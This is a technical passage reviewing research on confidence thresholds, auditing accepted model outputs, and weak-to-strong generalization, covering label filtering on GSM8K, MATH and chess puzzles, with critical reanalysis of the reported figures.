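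### What separate thresholds cost

In the worked example, no threshold gets the error rate on hard items below 33%. If the error rate were limited to 10% for each kind of item, all 400 hard items would have to go to the reviewer. All 600 easy answers could pass, because only 60 of them are wrong. The reviewer would then check 400 items instead of 480, and 60 errors, all on easy items, would pass instead of 52.

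Actual systems also need a safety margin, which makes them stricter. Salem and colleagues' full method sets thresholds for several groups at once and corrects for the number of groups. When the mix of questions didn't change, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of them under this method, compared with 85% under a single threshold. Its error rate under the full method was 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, so the method must have rejected many answers it could safely have kept.

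Each group also needs its own labelled items. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, a team needs at least 29 labelled items that pass the threshold, even if none of them is wrong. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B using only questions from a new test. With 25 labelled questions, they could accept none of the model's answers. They accepted 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

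The labels must be accurate too. After Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Qwen3-4B's retention under a single threshold fell from 85% to 8.5%. Human labels are most likely to be wrong on hard items.

Group-by-group corrections can be useless or harmful when there are too few labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that accepts its confident judgments and escalates the rest. As expected from the hard-easy effect, temperature scaling raised the judge's confidence on the RewardBench test, where it did well, and lowered its confidence on the harder JudgeBench. But the corrections relied on 64 and 32 judgments, and both made the probabilities worse on new items.

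*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) likewise found that calibrating each group separately could widen the gaps between groups when some had few labelled members. A group with no labelled members gets no correction of its own. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates model judges by group, warns that its method may not protect groups that are absent from the calibration data.

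The choice of groups to check also matters. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, found that predicted ranges contained the true value about as often as promised for groups defined by sex, age, education or race. For groups at high clinical risk, the ranges contained it less often than promised, by an average of 6.1 percentage points, which a check by sex and age alone would have missed.

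Separate calibration can work well with enough data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) tested a model that classifies chemical compounds. When all compounds shared one calibration, the model was right on 89.7% of those it accepted, but on only 58.4% of those in the rarer class. Calibrating each class separately raised accuracy on the rarer class to 88.8%.

A guarantee for each group is still of limited use if it includes cases the system doesn't answer. Many systems use conformal prediction, which lists every label the model can't rule out and guarantees that the list will contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. When both labels of a yes-or-no question are on the list, the system refers the case instead of answering, but the case counts as a success because the list contains the true label.

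*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) shows the consequence for people aged 60 and over. The list contained the right label in 82% of cases, and the system referred 59% of cases. The 18% of lists without the right label must all have been among the 41% of cases the system decided itself, so 44% of those decisions were wrong. Separate calibration raised the share of correct lists to 90% by referring 71% of cases, but by the same arithmetic, about 35% of the remaining decisions would still have been wrong. Limiting the error rate among the cases the system decides itself, as Jung and colleagues and Salem and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

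### Checking the answers that passed

Confident errors are never referred, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers. In the worked example, a random audit of 52 of the 520 accepted answers would include about 12 hard ones, 4 of them wrong, and about 40 easy ones, 1 of them wrong. The audit would reveal the high error rate on hard items but leave about 47 of the 52 accepted errors uncorrected.

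*KernelAudit* (2026) audited programs that language models had written for graphics chips in this way. Automatic tests, not confidence, decided which programs to accept. A second automatic check sorted the accepted programs into "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive", and people examined a random sample of each. In one collection of 229 accepted programs, they examined 43 and judged 14 (33%) defective. They had sampled the "pass" programs most heavily and found no defects there, so weighting each category by its real size raises the estimated share of defective programs to about 49%.

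Such estimates don't require the model judges to be accurate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model labels with human labels on a random 5 to 15% of items to estimate an average. In its tests, the estimates remained valid when the judges were biased or made nearly the same errors. Worse judges only made the estimates less precise. The method doesn't identify which unaudited labels are wrong.

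An audit can also show where reviewers should spend their time. In the worked example, 33% of the accepted hard answers are wrong, compared with 24% of the rejected easy ones, yet an ordinary filter sends only rejected answers for review. If reviewers instead checked all 400 hard items and 80 of the rejected easy ones, they would still do 480 reviews but would leave about 41 errors instead of 52.

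## Mathematics problems labelled by a weaker model

Sending doubtful answers to a reviewer works only if the reviewer knows more than the judge. Some tasks may have no such reviewer. If a future model writes a million lines of code, people may be unable to tell whether the code is safe. Any labels they produce to train that model will then contain errors that nobody can find.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this problem with today's models. A weak model labels the data in place of people, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Because the researchers know the true answers, they can measure how much damage the wrong labels do.

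### Training on weak labels

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new items. These are the weak labels.
2. Train a larger model on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the true labels for the same items. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the result of step 2 between the weak model's score and the ceiling:

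PGR = (score after weak labels − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

In one experiment described below, a weak model got 74.80% right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A strong model got 75.20% after training on the weak model's labels and 80.36% after training on true answers, so the PGR is 0.40 / 5.56, or 7.2%. PGR is negative if the strong model ends up worse than the weak one, and it can exceed 100%. When the ceiling is close to the weak score, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in PGR. Here, one extra point of accuracy adds 18 points of PGR.

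In Burns and colleagues' tests, strong models trained on weaker models' labels almost always did better than the weaker models. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that strong models can outperform the weak ones because they already have much of the ability they need, so the labels mainly have to show which task to do.

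But the strong model also learns the weaker model's mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the two models differed greatly in ability, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data.

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried a confidence filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the weak model was most confident in. The filter helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were right, even though the weak model's confidence was well calibrated. Similarly, filtering was worthwhile for the speech recognisers only when the labels were poor.

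Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, designed an early filter for this setting. They asked the weak model each question several times, with the answer options reordered or the question reworded, and kept the half of the questions where its answers varied least. With the same amount of training data, filtering improved results in 14 of 16 combinations of models and question sets.

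On GSM8K, the gains were only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Llama 3 8B, trained on filtered labels from Mistral-7B, got 9.6% right, still below its teacher's 11.6%. Weighting each answer by how often it appeared, without dropping any, gave 10.8%.

### Ten attempts at each problem

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied more closely what such a filter does to mathematics problems. They used 7,000 training problems from GSM8K and 6,000 from MATH, a harder set with difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. They trained Llama 3 70B on labels from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and DeepSeek 67B on labels from DeepSeek 7B Chat.

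The weak model solves each problem ten times, writing out its reasoning. The most common final answer becomes the label, and the confidence is the share of attempts that reach it. If seven attempts end in 42, the label is 42 and the confidence is 70%. The strong model then trains on the problems whose confidence reaches a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 70%, so a problem passes when at least seven of the weak model's ten answers agree. A problem that the model solves on 90% of attempts passes about 99% of the time. If the model solves a problem on only half of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common of the ten answers will almost always be right, but the problem passes just 17% of the time. If the model gives the same wrong answer on 80% of attempts, the problem passes 88% of the time.

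As Shi and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, the labels that passed became more accurate. But on MATH, the mean difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share from counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. If 10.79% is the share in the whole set, a counting or probability problem was about 40% as likely to pass the strictest filter as an average problem.

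If labels on easier problems are more accurate, part of the rise in label accuracy must come from this change in the mix. For example, if 90% of the labels are right on 100 easy problems and 40% are right on 100 hard ones, 65% are right overall. A filter that keeps a random 80 of the easy problems and a random 20 of the hard ones raises overall accuracy to 80%, even though it doesn't favour right labels within either group and 60% of the hard labels it keeps are still wrong.

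To tell whether the real filter did better than this, we would need to know what share of the problems it kept at each difficulty level had wrong labels. Shi and colleagues show that the filter removed hard problems, but they report label accuracy by threshold, not by difficulty level.

### When a stricter filter hurts

The table gives the strong model's accuracy on test problems, in per cent, after training at each threshold.

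| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.20 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.37 | 27.2 | 68.68 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.51 | 29.8 | 70.96 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 30.0 | 69.74 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 31.4 | 70.35 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 33.2 | 69.14 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 32.6 | 68.38 | 12.0 |
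| 100% | 78.16 | 22.6 | 67.55 | – |
| *Weak model* | 74.80 | 23.8 | 48.36 | 11.4 |
| *Ceiling* | 80.36 | 33.2 | 75.66 | 19.6 |

The Llama 3 figures for MATH come from the appendix, which gives a score of 27.2% without a filter and 34.4% with the best filter. Only these figures match the published PGRs of 36.17% and 112.77%. The main text gives the unfiltered score as 18.2%, which would be below the weak model's score and give a PGR of −60%. It also gives the best filtered score as 34.0% in one place and 34.4% in another. Filtering therefore added about 7 points on MATH, rather than the 16 or so implied by the main text.

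On MATH, Llama 3 improved up to a threshold of 70% and then got worse. When the filter required all ten of the weaker teacher's attempts to agree, Llama 3 scored below that teacher. DeepSeek did best at the loosest threshold, and from 60% upwards it did worse than with no filter. DeepSeek's teacher solved only 11.4% of the test problems, so the teacher's ten attempts probably seldom agreed. A threshold that suits one teacher can therefore be far too strict for another.

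On GSM8K, Llama 3 showed most of its improvement by 30%, and its scores between 30% and 90% differ by little more than chance. Some of that improvement may come from using the most common of ten answers as the label, since the run with no filter seems to have used a single answer per problem.

As with the speech transcripts, a strong model can learn from the correct parts of a solution whose final answer is wrong. When Shi and colleagues trained on bare answers to GSM8K problems instead of worked solutions, the strong model got 13.64% right, below its teacher's 14.6%. This may help explain the low GSM8K scores in Guo and Yang's experiments, where the models had to give the number before explaining it.

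Shi and colleagues blame the decline at strict thresholds on the loss of hard and varied problems. That is plausible, but raising the threshold also shrinks the training set, which could be harmful by itself. Burns and colleagues separated the effects of difficulty and training set size on a group of language tasks. They trained models on true labels, kept the number of examples fixed, and varied only the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, although small models got worse once the examples were too hard for them. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well too, and some researchers consider hard examples largely unnecessary.

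### How a model can learn what the filter left out

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a student can handle items its teacher did not label. They call this coverage expansion. An item is covered if it has a weak label and uncovered otherwise. Two items are neighbours if they are very similar, such as two wordings of the same review.

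If the student treats neighbours alike and gets an uncovered item wrong, it also gets that item's covered neighbours wrong. When most of those neighbours have correct labels, the student's wrong answers conflict with the training labels, and training pushes the student to correct them. The student then can't fit the covered items well while making many mistakes on the uncovered ones.

This only works if the uncovered items have enough covered neighbours. The theory measures this with a number *c*. Any group that makes up a share *u* of the uncovered items must have neighbours that make up more than *c* × *u* of the correctly labelled covered items, and likewise of the incorrectly labelled ones. In the simplest case, where the student always treats neighbours alike and every relevant group meets the condition, the bound for each class is:

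error on uncovered items ≤ (*e* − *cα*) / [*c*(1 − 2*α*)]

*α* is the share of weak labels that are wrong, and *e* is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels on covered items. The bound requires *α* to be below one half and *e* to be less than *c*(1 − *α*). Suppose 10% of the weak labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 12% of them.

| *c* | Highest possible error on uncovered items |
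|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | No guarantee |

The teacher and student are the same in every row. Only the links between covered and uncovered items change, weakening until the theory no longer gives a useful guarantee.

Hunter Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by looking at those two words. It then repeats all the teacher's errors and can do no better than guess on reviews that contain neither word.

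Their actual student used a pretrained representation that places reviews with similar meanings close together. In the worst of five runs, it got 16% of the uncovered negative reviews and 29% of the uncovered positive ones wrong, much better than guessing. It also corrected many of the teacher's errors on covered negative reviews, lowering the error rate from 11% to 4%. On covered positive reviews, its error rate was 35%, slightly higher than the teacher's 33%.

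A student can therefore fail to learn beyond the filtered set if it can copy the teacher's mistakes without making its other answers worse, if it treats similar items differently, or if the uncovered items have too few correctly labelled neighbours. The last is the danger when a filter removes most of the hard problems.

Burns and colleagues found a similar limit with chess puzzles labelled with the correct moves. Models trained only on easy puzzles often improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

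Shi and colleagues use the theory to explain their results, arguing that a stricter filter lowers *α* but makes the covered problems less like the uncovered ones. This is a helpful way to think about the trade-off, but they didn't measure *c* for their problems. The theory also concerns classification, and it requires that fewer than half of the labels be wrong. Llama 3's teacher solved only 23.8% of the MATH test, so without a filter its labels would probably not meet this requirement.

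### Relabelling the discarded problems

Their second stage relies on the strong model having learned to solve some of the problems its teacher could not. After training on the filtered set, the strong model attempts each discarded problem several times. They keep the problems on which its answers agree enough to pass a second threshold, add them to the filtered set, and train a fresh copy of the original strong model on the combined set.

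This brought the mix of topics and difficulty levels back towards that of the original problems. When Shi and colleagues skipped the second threshold and returned all the discarded problems with their new labels, Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K fell in three of four runs and stayed the same in the other. With a well-chosen second threshold, it rose in all four.

The confident errors that passed the first filter stay in the training data, as they do with the method that corrects rejected images for FixMatch. The relabelled problems can add new errors made by the strong model.

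### How much the second stage adds

With Llama 3 on GSM8K, filtering raised accuracy from 75.20% to 80.28%, and recovering discarded problems raised it to 81.50%. The first gain is 67 more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions, and the second is 16 more. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the second gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance. It looks much larger when measured by PGR, which rises from 98.56% to 120.50% with the same 16 answers.

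The second-stage run that scored 81.50% used the problems kept at a threshold of 60%, where the first stage had scored 80.07%, rather than building on the run that scored 80.28%. On MATH, the best second-stage result was 35.2%, only four problems out of 500 above the best first-stage result.

These results are also the best of many threshold combinations compared on the test questions, so they are probably partly due to luck. Comparing every second-stage run with the first-stage run it built on is more informative.

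| Models and test | Second-stage runs | Runs that improved | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 16 | 16 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 15 | 4 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 16 | 12 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 13 | 8 | +0.1 |

The runs in each row share test questions and much of their training data, so they are not independent. Still, 16 improvements out of 16 are better evidence than one high score, so the second stage probably helps a little on GSM8K.

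On MATH, the second stage made Llama 3 worse in most runs. Shi and colleagues describe its benefit as consistent across first-stage thresholds, but for Llama 3 on MATH this is true only if one picks the best second threshold each time. Someone without the true answers could not do that. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds automatically is still an open problem.

Shi and colleagues also tested ten second-stage DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, and nine of them beat the first-stage model they built on. The best score rose from 19.96% in the first stage to 21.30% in the second, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The combination that did best on the 500-problem test scored 20.90% on the larger one, and its PGR fell from 127% on the smaller test to 107%.

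A third round of relabelling with DeepSeek added 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. On each dataset, only one of the three thresholds tried in that round did better than the second stage.

PGR can exceed 100% without the weak labels being more accurate than the true ones. The ceiling is the score of one model trained on the reference solutions, and solutions written by a chat model may be easier to learn from. The weak models had already been trained by their developers to follow instructions and the strong ones had not, so part of what the strong models learned may have been how to set out a solution.

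### Using what the strong model already knows

Shi and colleagues ask the strong model for labels only after the weak model has failed to give confident ones. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reverse the order and use the strong model's own answer wherever it is likely to know. (Hao Lang led this study, and Hunter Lang the work on coverage expansion.)

They first give the strong model science questions from a set called ARC, for which the true answers are available. From its right and wrong answers, it learns to predict whether it will answer a given question correctly. On a new set, a question with a predicted chance above 0.8 gets the strong model's own answer as its label. Every other question keeps its weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

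new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels on similar questions

Each label is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. If the weak model gives 0.48 and similar questions average 0.90, the adjustment raises the label to 0.52, which flips it from "wrong" to "right". It can't flip labels below about 0.44 or above about 0.56, so it barely changes the weak model's confident errors. But unlike a filter, the method keeps every question.

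The table gives accuracy on three question sets, in per cent, with the small model Qwen-1.8B teaching Qwen-14B.

| Training of the strong model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Weak labels, plus learning to predict its own success on ARC | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| Full method | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| True labels | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

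The full method added about 2.5 points on each set. Much of this came from the extra training on ARC, which uses true labels that the plain method doesn't have. Choosing and adjusting the labels added another 0.6 to 1.6 points. On BoolQ, the full method was only 0.06 points ahead of the best competing method, which changes how the strong model learns from the weak labels.

Confidence filtering depends on whether the strong model can predict its own success on questions unlike those it practised on. Hao Lang and colleagues measured this as the probability that the model predicts success more strongly for a question it answers correctly than for one it gets wrong. Random predictions would score 50%.

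| Question set | Trained on the same set | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92% | 89% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 88% | 80% |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 85% | 79% |
| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 73% | 64% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 69% | 48% |

The predictions were worst on Winogrande and GSM8K, which were also much harder for the model than SciQ and CosmosQA. The ability to make these predictions did not generalize to GSM8K at all, although Hao Lang and colleagues conclude that it generalizes to other tasks and levels of difficulty. A threshold on the GSM8K predictions would accept about the same proportion of the strong model's wrong answers as of its right ones.

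The GSM8K questions differ from ARC in both subject and difficulty, so either difference could be responsible. Training on mathematics problems with known answers raised the figure to 69%, but this isn't possible for problems so hard that nobody has reliable answers.

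## Chess puzzles and a learned predictor of which labels are right

Hao Lang and colleagues trained a strong model to predict its own success. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses a small separate network to predict the weak model's success from that model's internal activations. The paper's most detailed tests use chess puzzles, as did some of the first weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues.

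Chess suits the question because every puzzle on the website Lichess has a difficulty rating based on how human players do on it. A chess engine can also be used to check whether a move that differs from the official answer is good.

### How the filter works

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. The filter uses the last layer's activations at the last token of the answer. By then the model has processed both the question and its answer, so these activations may contain information about whether the answer is right.

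Building the filter takes four steps:

1. The weak model answers puzzles with known solutions.
2. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
3. They train a small network to predict that mark from the activations. Its output is a score between 0 and 1.
4. The weak model answers new puzzles, and the filter keeps the labels with the highest scores.

The score estimates the probability that a label is right, so it is a kind of confidence. But it comes from a second network trained on examples of the weak model's mistakes.

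With Qwen3-0.6B as the weak model, the filter scored a right label above a wrong one 91% of the time. In separate tests on other puzzles, the figure was 96% with activations from the last layer and 77% with those from the first. It fell to 74% with activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered. The filter therefore seems to respond to the particular answer as well as to how hard the puzzle is.

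The filter needs labelled data. In the same tests, the figure rose from 76% with 100 labelled puzzles to 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. The main chess filter seems to have used 50,000, since its scores match those of a version trained on that many. The weak models also needed 10,000 labelled puzzles of their own, because without them they often failed to write a valid move.

Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles, so anyone with enough true labels to build this filter could have trained the student directly on about as many true labels.

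### Results on chess

Qwen3-0.6B, which got 6.9% of the test puzzles right, labelled the training puzzles for five Qwen3 students, including a fresh copy of itself. OLMo2-1B, which got 28.5% right, did the same for three OLMo2 students. The table gives each student's accuracy (%) by how the researchers chose its training puzzles. "Token probability" is the average log-probability of the weak model's answer. Students in the last column trained on true labels for the same number of puzzles.

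| Student | Random | Token probability | Stated confidence | Learned filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
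| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The learned filter beat random selection for every student and beat token probability for all but one. Selecting by the weak model's stated confidence did worse than random selection for four of the five Qwen3 students. An uninformative score should have done about as well as random selection, so stated confidence may have favoured wrong moves or less useful puzzles.

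The filter did significantly better than true labels for four students and significantly worse for three. The significance tests account for chance in the test puzzles but not for differences between training runs. Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 true labels and 36.3% after training on 50,000, so a difference of two points between runs may not mean much. The 14B student's lead of 4.2 points and the two larger OLMo2 students' deficits of 12 and 13 points are more convincing.

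Surprisingly, Qwen3-14B in the random column came within two points of its score with true labels, although its teacher got only 6.9% of test puzzles right. Untrained students scored zero, partly because they often wrote invalid moves, so a large part of the training may just have taught them how to write an answer.

The labels may also have been right more than 6.9% of the time. On the puzzles used to check the filter, its scores had a mean squared error of 0.113. If the teacher had been right on 6.9% of those puzzles, giving every label a score of 0.069 would have produced an error of 0.064. A filter as well calibrated as this one should not have a much larger error than that, so the teacher was probably right on more than 6.9% of those puzzles.

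The researchers also built a chain in which each Qwen3 student became the teacher of the next larger one. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% at the end of the chain, compared with 46.1% when Qwen3-8B taught it directly and 39.1% in a chain with random selection. Each new teacher has different activations, so each step presumably needs a new filter trained on labelled puzzles.

### Controlling for easier puzzles

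For Qwen3-0.6B's labels, the learned filter kept puzzles with lower ratings than random selection or either confidence measure did. To test whether the easier puzzles explained the students' gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues sorted the pool into rating bands and drew puzzles at random from each band, in the same proportions as in the filter's selection. This gave a training set as easy as the filter's, but chosen without regard to whether the labels were right.

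The table compares these students with others, again in per cent.

| Training puzzles and labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, teacher's labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles matched for difficulty, teacher's labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filter's puzzles, teacher's labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filter's puzzles, true labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
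| Random puzzles, true labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The easier mix helped the two smaller students by 2.7 points each and hurt the two larger ones by 1.0 and 2.2 points. It accounts for most of the filter's advantage over random selection for the 1.7B student, about a third for the 4B student, and none for the other two.

The control is meant to change difficulty while leaving label noise the same. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the share of correct labels as comparable to random selection but give no figure. If the teacher does better on easier puzzles, as one would expect, the matched set had more correct labels. Some of the smaller students' gain could then come from cleaner labels. The larger students' losses would be harder to attribute to label noise, because their labels would have been at least as good.

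For the 4B and 8B students, cleaner labels seem to explain most of what the filter achieved, since random puzzles with true labels worked about as well. The 14B student also benefited from the filter's choice of puzzles. Even when every label was true, it scored 3.7 points higher when trained on those puzzles than when trained on random ones.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter's puzzles pushed the student's predictions in more similar directions during training, and suggest that this makes learning more stable. But a set of puzzles with little variety would also push predictions in similar directions. A further control, using true labels on random puzzles matched for difficulty, would show whether the lower ratings of the filter's puzzles helped the 14B student.

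### Confident errors that were good moves

About 4.7% of the labels that the filter kept from Qwen3-0.6B disagreed with the official solution, or roughly 2,400 confident errors in a training set of 50,000. But the official solution lists only one best move per puzzle, and the researchers counted any other move as wrong, even when both moves give checkmate.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to compare the position after the official move with the position after the teacher's move. The teacher's move was often as good or better. They also report that 66.1% of the retained moves led to a winning mate, apparently counting only the disputed ones. The true error rate among the moves the filter retained must therefore be lower than 4.7%, but they don't say by how much.

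They then replaced the disputed labels with the official moves. All four students in the table above did worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but the corrections clearly didn't help much.

On *Humanity's Last Exam* and MultiNLI too, some confident answers may have been marked wrong only because the reference labels were faulty. In chess, an engine can be used to check a disputed label, but few other subjects have such a reliable tool.

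### Choosing a threshold for 10% noise

The main experiments kept a fixed number of labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried limiting the error rate instead, much as Jung and colleagues did for model judges. They used 3,000 labelled puzzles and a limit of 10%, and calculated the upper limit on the true error rate at each threshold as:

upper limit = *r* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of labelled puzzles that pass the threshold, *r* is the share of those puzzles whose labels are wrong, and *δ*, which they set at 10%, is the accepted risk that the true share is above the upper limit. They chose the lowest threshold whose upper limit was no more than 10%.

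That threshold was 0.895. About 474 of the 3,000 puzzles passed it, which makes the square-root term 4.9 points, so no more than about 5% of those labels can have been wrong. On the rest of the pool, the same threshold kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't say which weak model produced these labels. If it was OLMo2-1B, whose labels were right 28.5% of the time, the filter kept at least half of the right labels, because at least 90% of the 16.1% of labels it kept were right.

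The formula is valid for a single threshold chosen in advance, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared up to 3,000. To allow for that, they would have to divide *δ* by 3,000. The square-root term would then be 10.4 points for 474 puzzles, so the threshold would fail even if every label were right. The lowest upper limit at any threshold would be about 15%, so none would pass. The result is therefore encouraging but carries no guarantee. They suggest comparing fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one set of labelled puzzles and checking it on another.

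Like other limits on an average, this one could also hide a much higher error rate on hard puzzles.

### What the filter kept at each level of difficulty

Results on mathematics problems show how large that difference can be. The researchers trained a filter on MATH and applied it to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems with difficulty ratings. They published how many labels the filter kept at each difficulty level and how many of those were right, so we can calculate both of the rates that matter for a filter. An answer counted as right if either an automatic check or a model judge accepted it.

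| Difficulty | Problems | Qwen3-1.7B: labels kept | Of these, wrong | Qwen3-8B: labels kept | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 71% | 20% | 78% | 15% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 31% | 33% | 43% | 27% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 9% | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 4% | 81% | 6% | 58% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 2% | 79% | 6% | 55% |
| All | 2,749 | 15% | 31% | 20% | 28% |

With the weaker teacher, the learned filter dropped 97% of the problems rated 4 or higher, and 41 of the 51 labels it kept on them were wrong. All the labels in each column passed the same cut-off, so a high score was a much less reliable sign of a correct label on a hard problem than on an easy one. The hard-easy effect produces this pattern, and training on the weak model's known mistakes did not remove it.

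The students, trained by reinforcement learning, still improved on AIME problems. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, training with the filter raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 19.6% for random selection and 22.9% for true labels. In this setting, a much larger model built to grade mathematics worked better as a filter, raising the score to 23.3%.

Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards in reinforcement learning are meaningless, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, which is less prone to this. It scored 45.8% on MATH problems before training and 51.1% after training on filtered labels from Gemma 3 1B. Training on labels selected at random or by either confidence measure lowered its score below 45.8%.

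A filter can also transfer between sets of multiple-choice questions. One trained on MMLU ranked right labels above wrong ones 92% of the time, averaged over five other question sets. The figure was at least 99.7% on three of these sets, which may mean that some of their questions were also in the filter's training data. On the other two it was 85% and 76%. A chess filter applied to multiple-choice questions ranked right labels above wrong ones only 56% of the time, close to chance.

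### The case for training on easy items

If a model learns as much from easy examples as from hard ones, it matters little that a filter drops the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, made an early and influential argument for this view. They gave models either easy or hard examples with true labels, then tested them only on hard questions. Their measure resembles PGR, but its starting point is the strong model's score without any examples:

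supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the 10-point gap between no examples and hard ones. For Llama-2-70B, this share was usually between 70% and 100% on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

Hard labels also cost more and are more often wrong. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, and found that easy examples gave better results on hard questions than hard examples did once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Most of the hardest Omni-MATH labels were still wrong after filtering, so given this result, a user of the filter had good reason to drop them.

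The models in these experiments saw only about ten examples in a prompt or 160 in training. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which gives less reason to expect that easy examples can teach a skill it lacks. The benefit also shrank when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

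Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated each question's difficulty by how thousands of language models had answered it, divided each of six question sets into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Training on the easiest or the hardest questions did not consistently improve results across the whole range.

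The two studies measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures usually had little to do with what models find hard. Some of Hase and colleagues' "hard" questions may therefore have been little harder for the model than the easy ones.

### Can hard examples do harm?

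Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, arguing that training a model on examples beyond its capacity makes it worse. Each example is a pair of answers to the same request, with one marked as preferred. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half the pairs and calculated how badly those models predicted the preferences in the other half.

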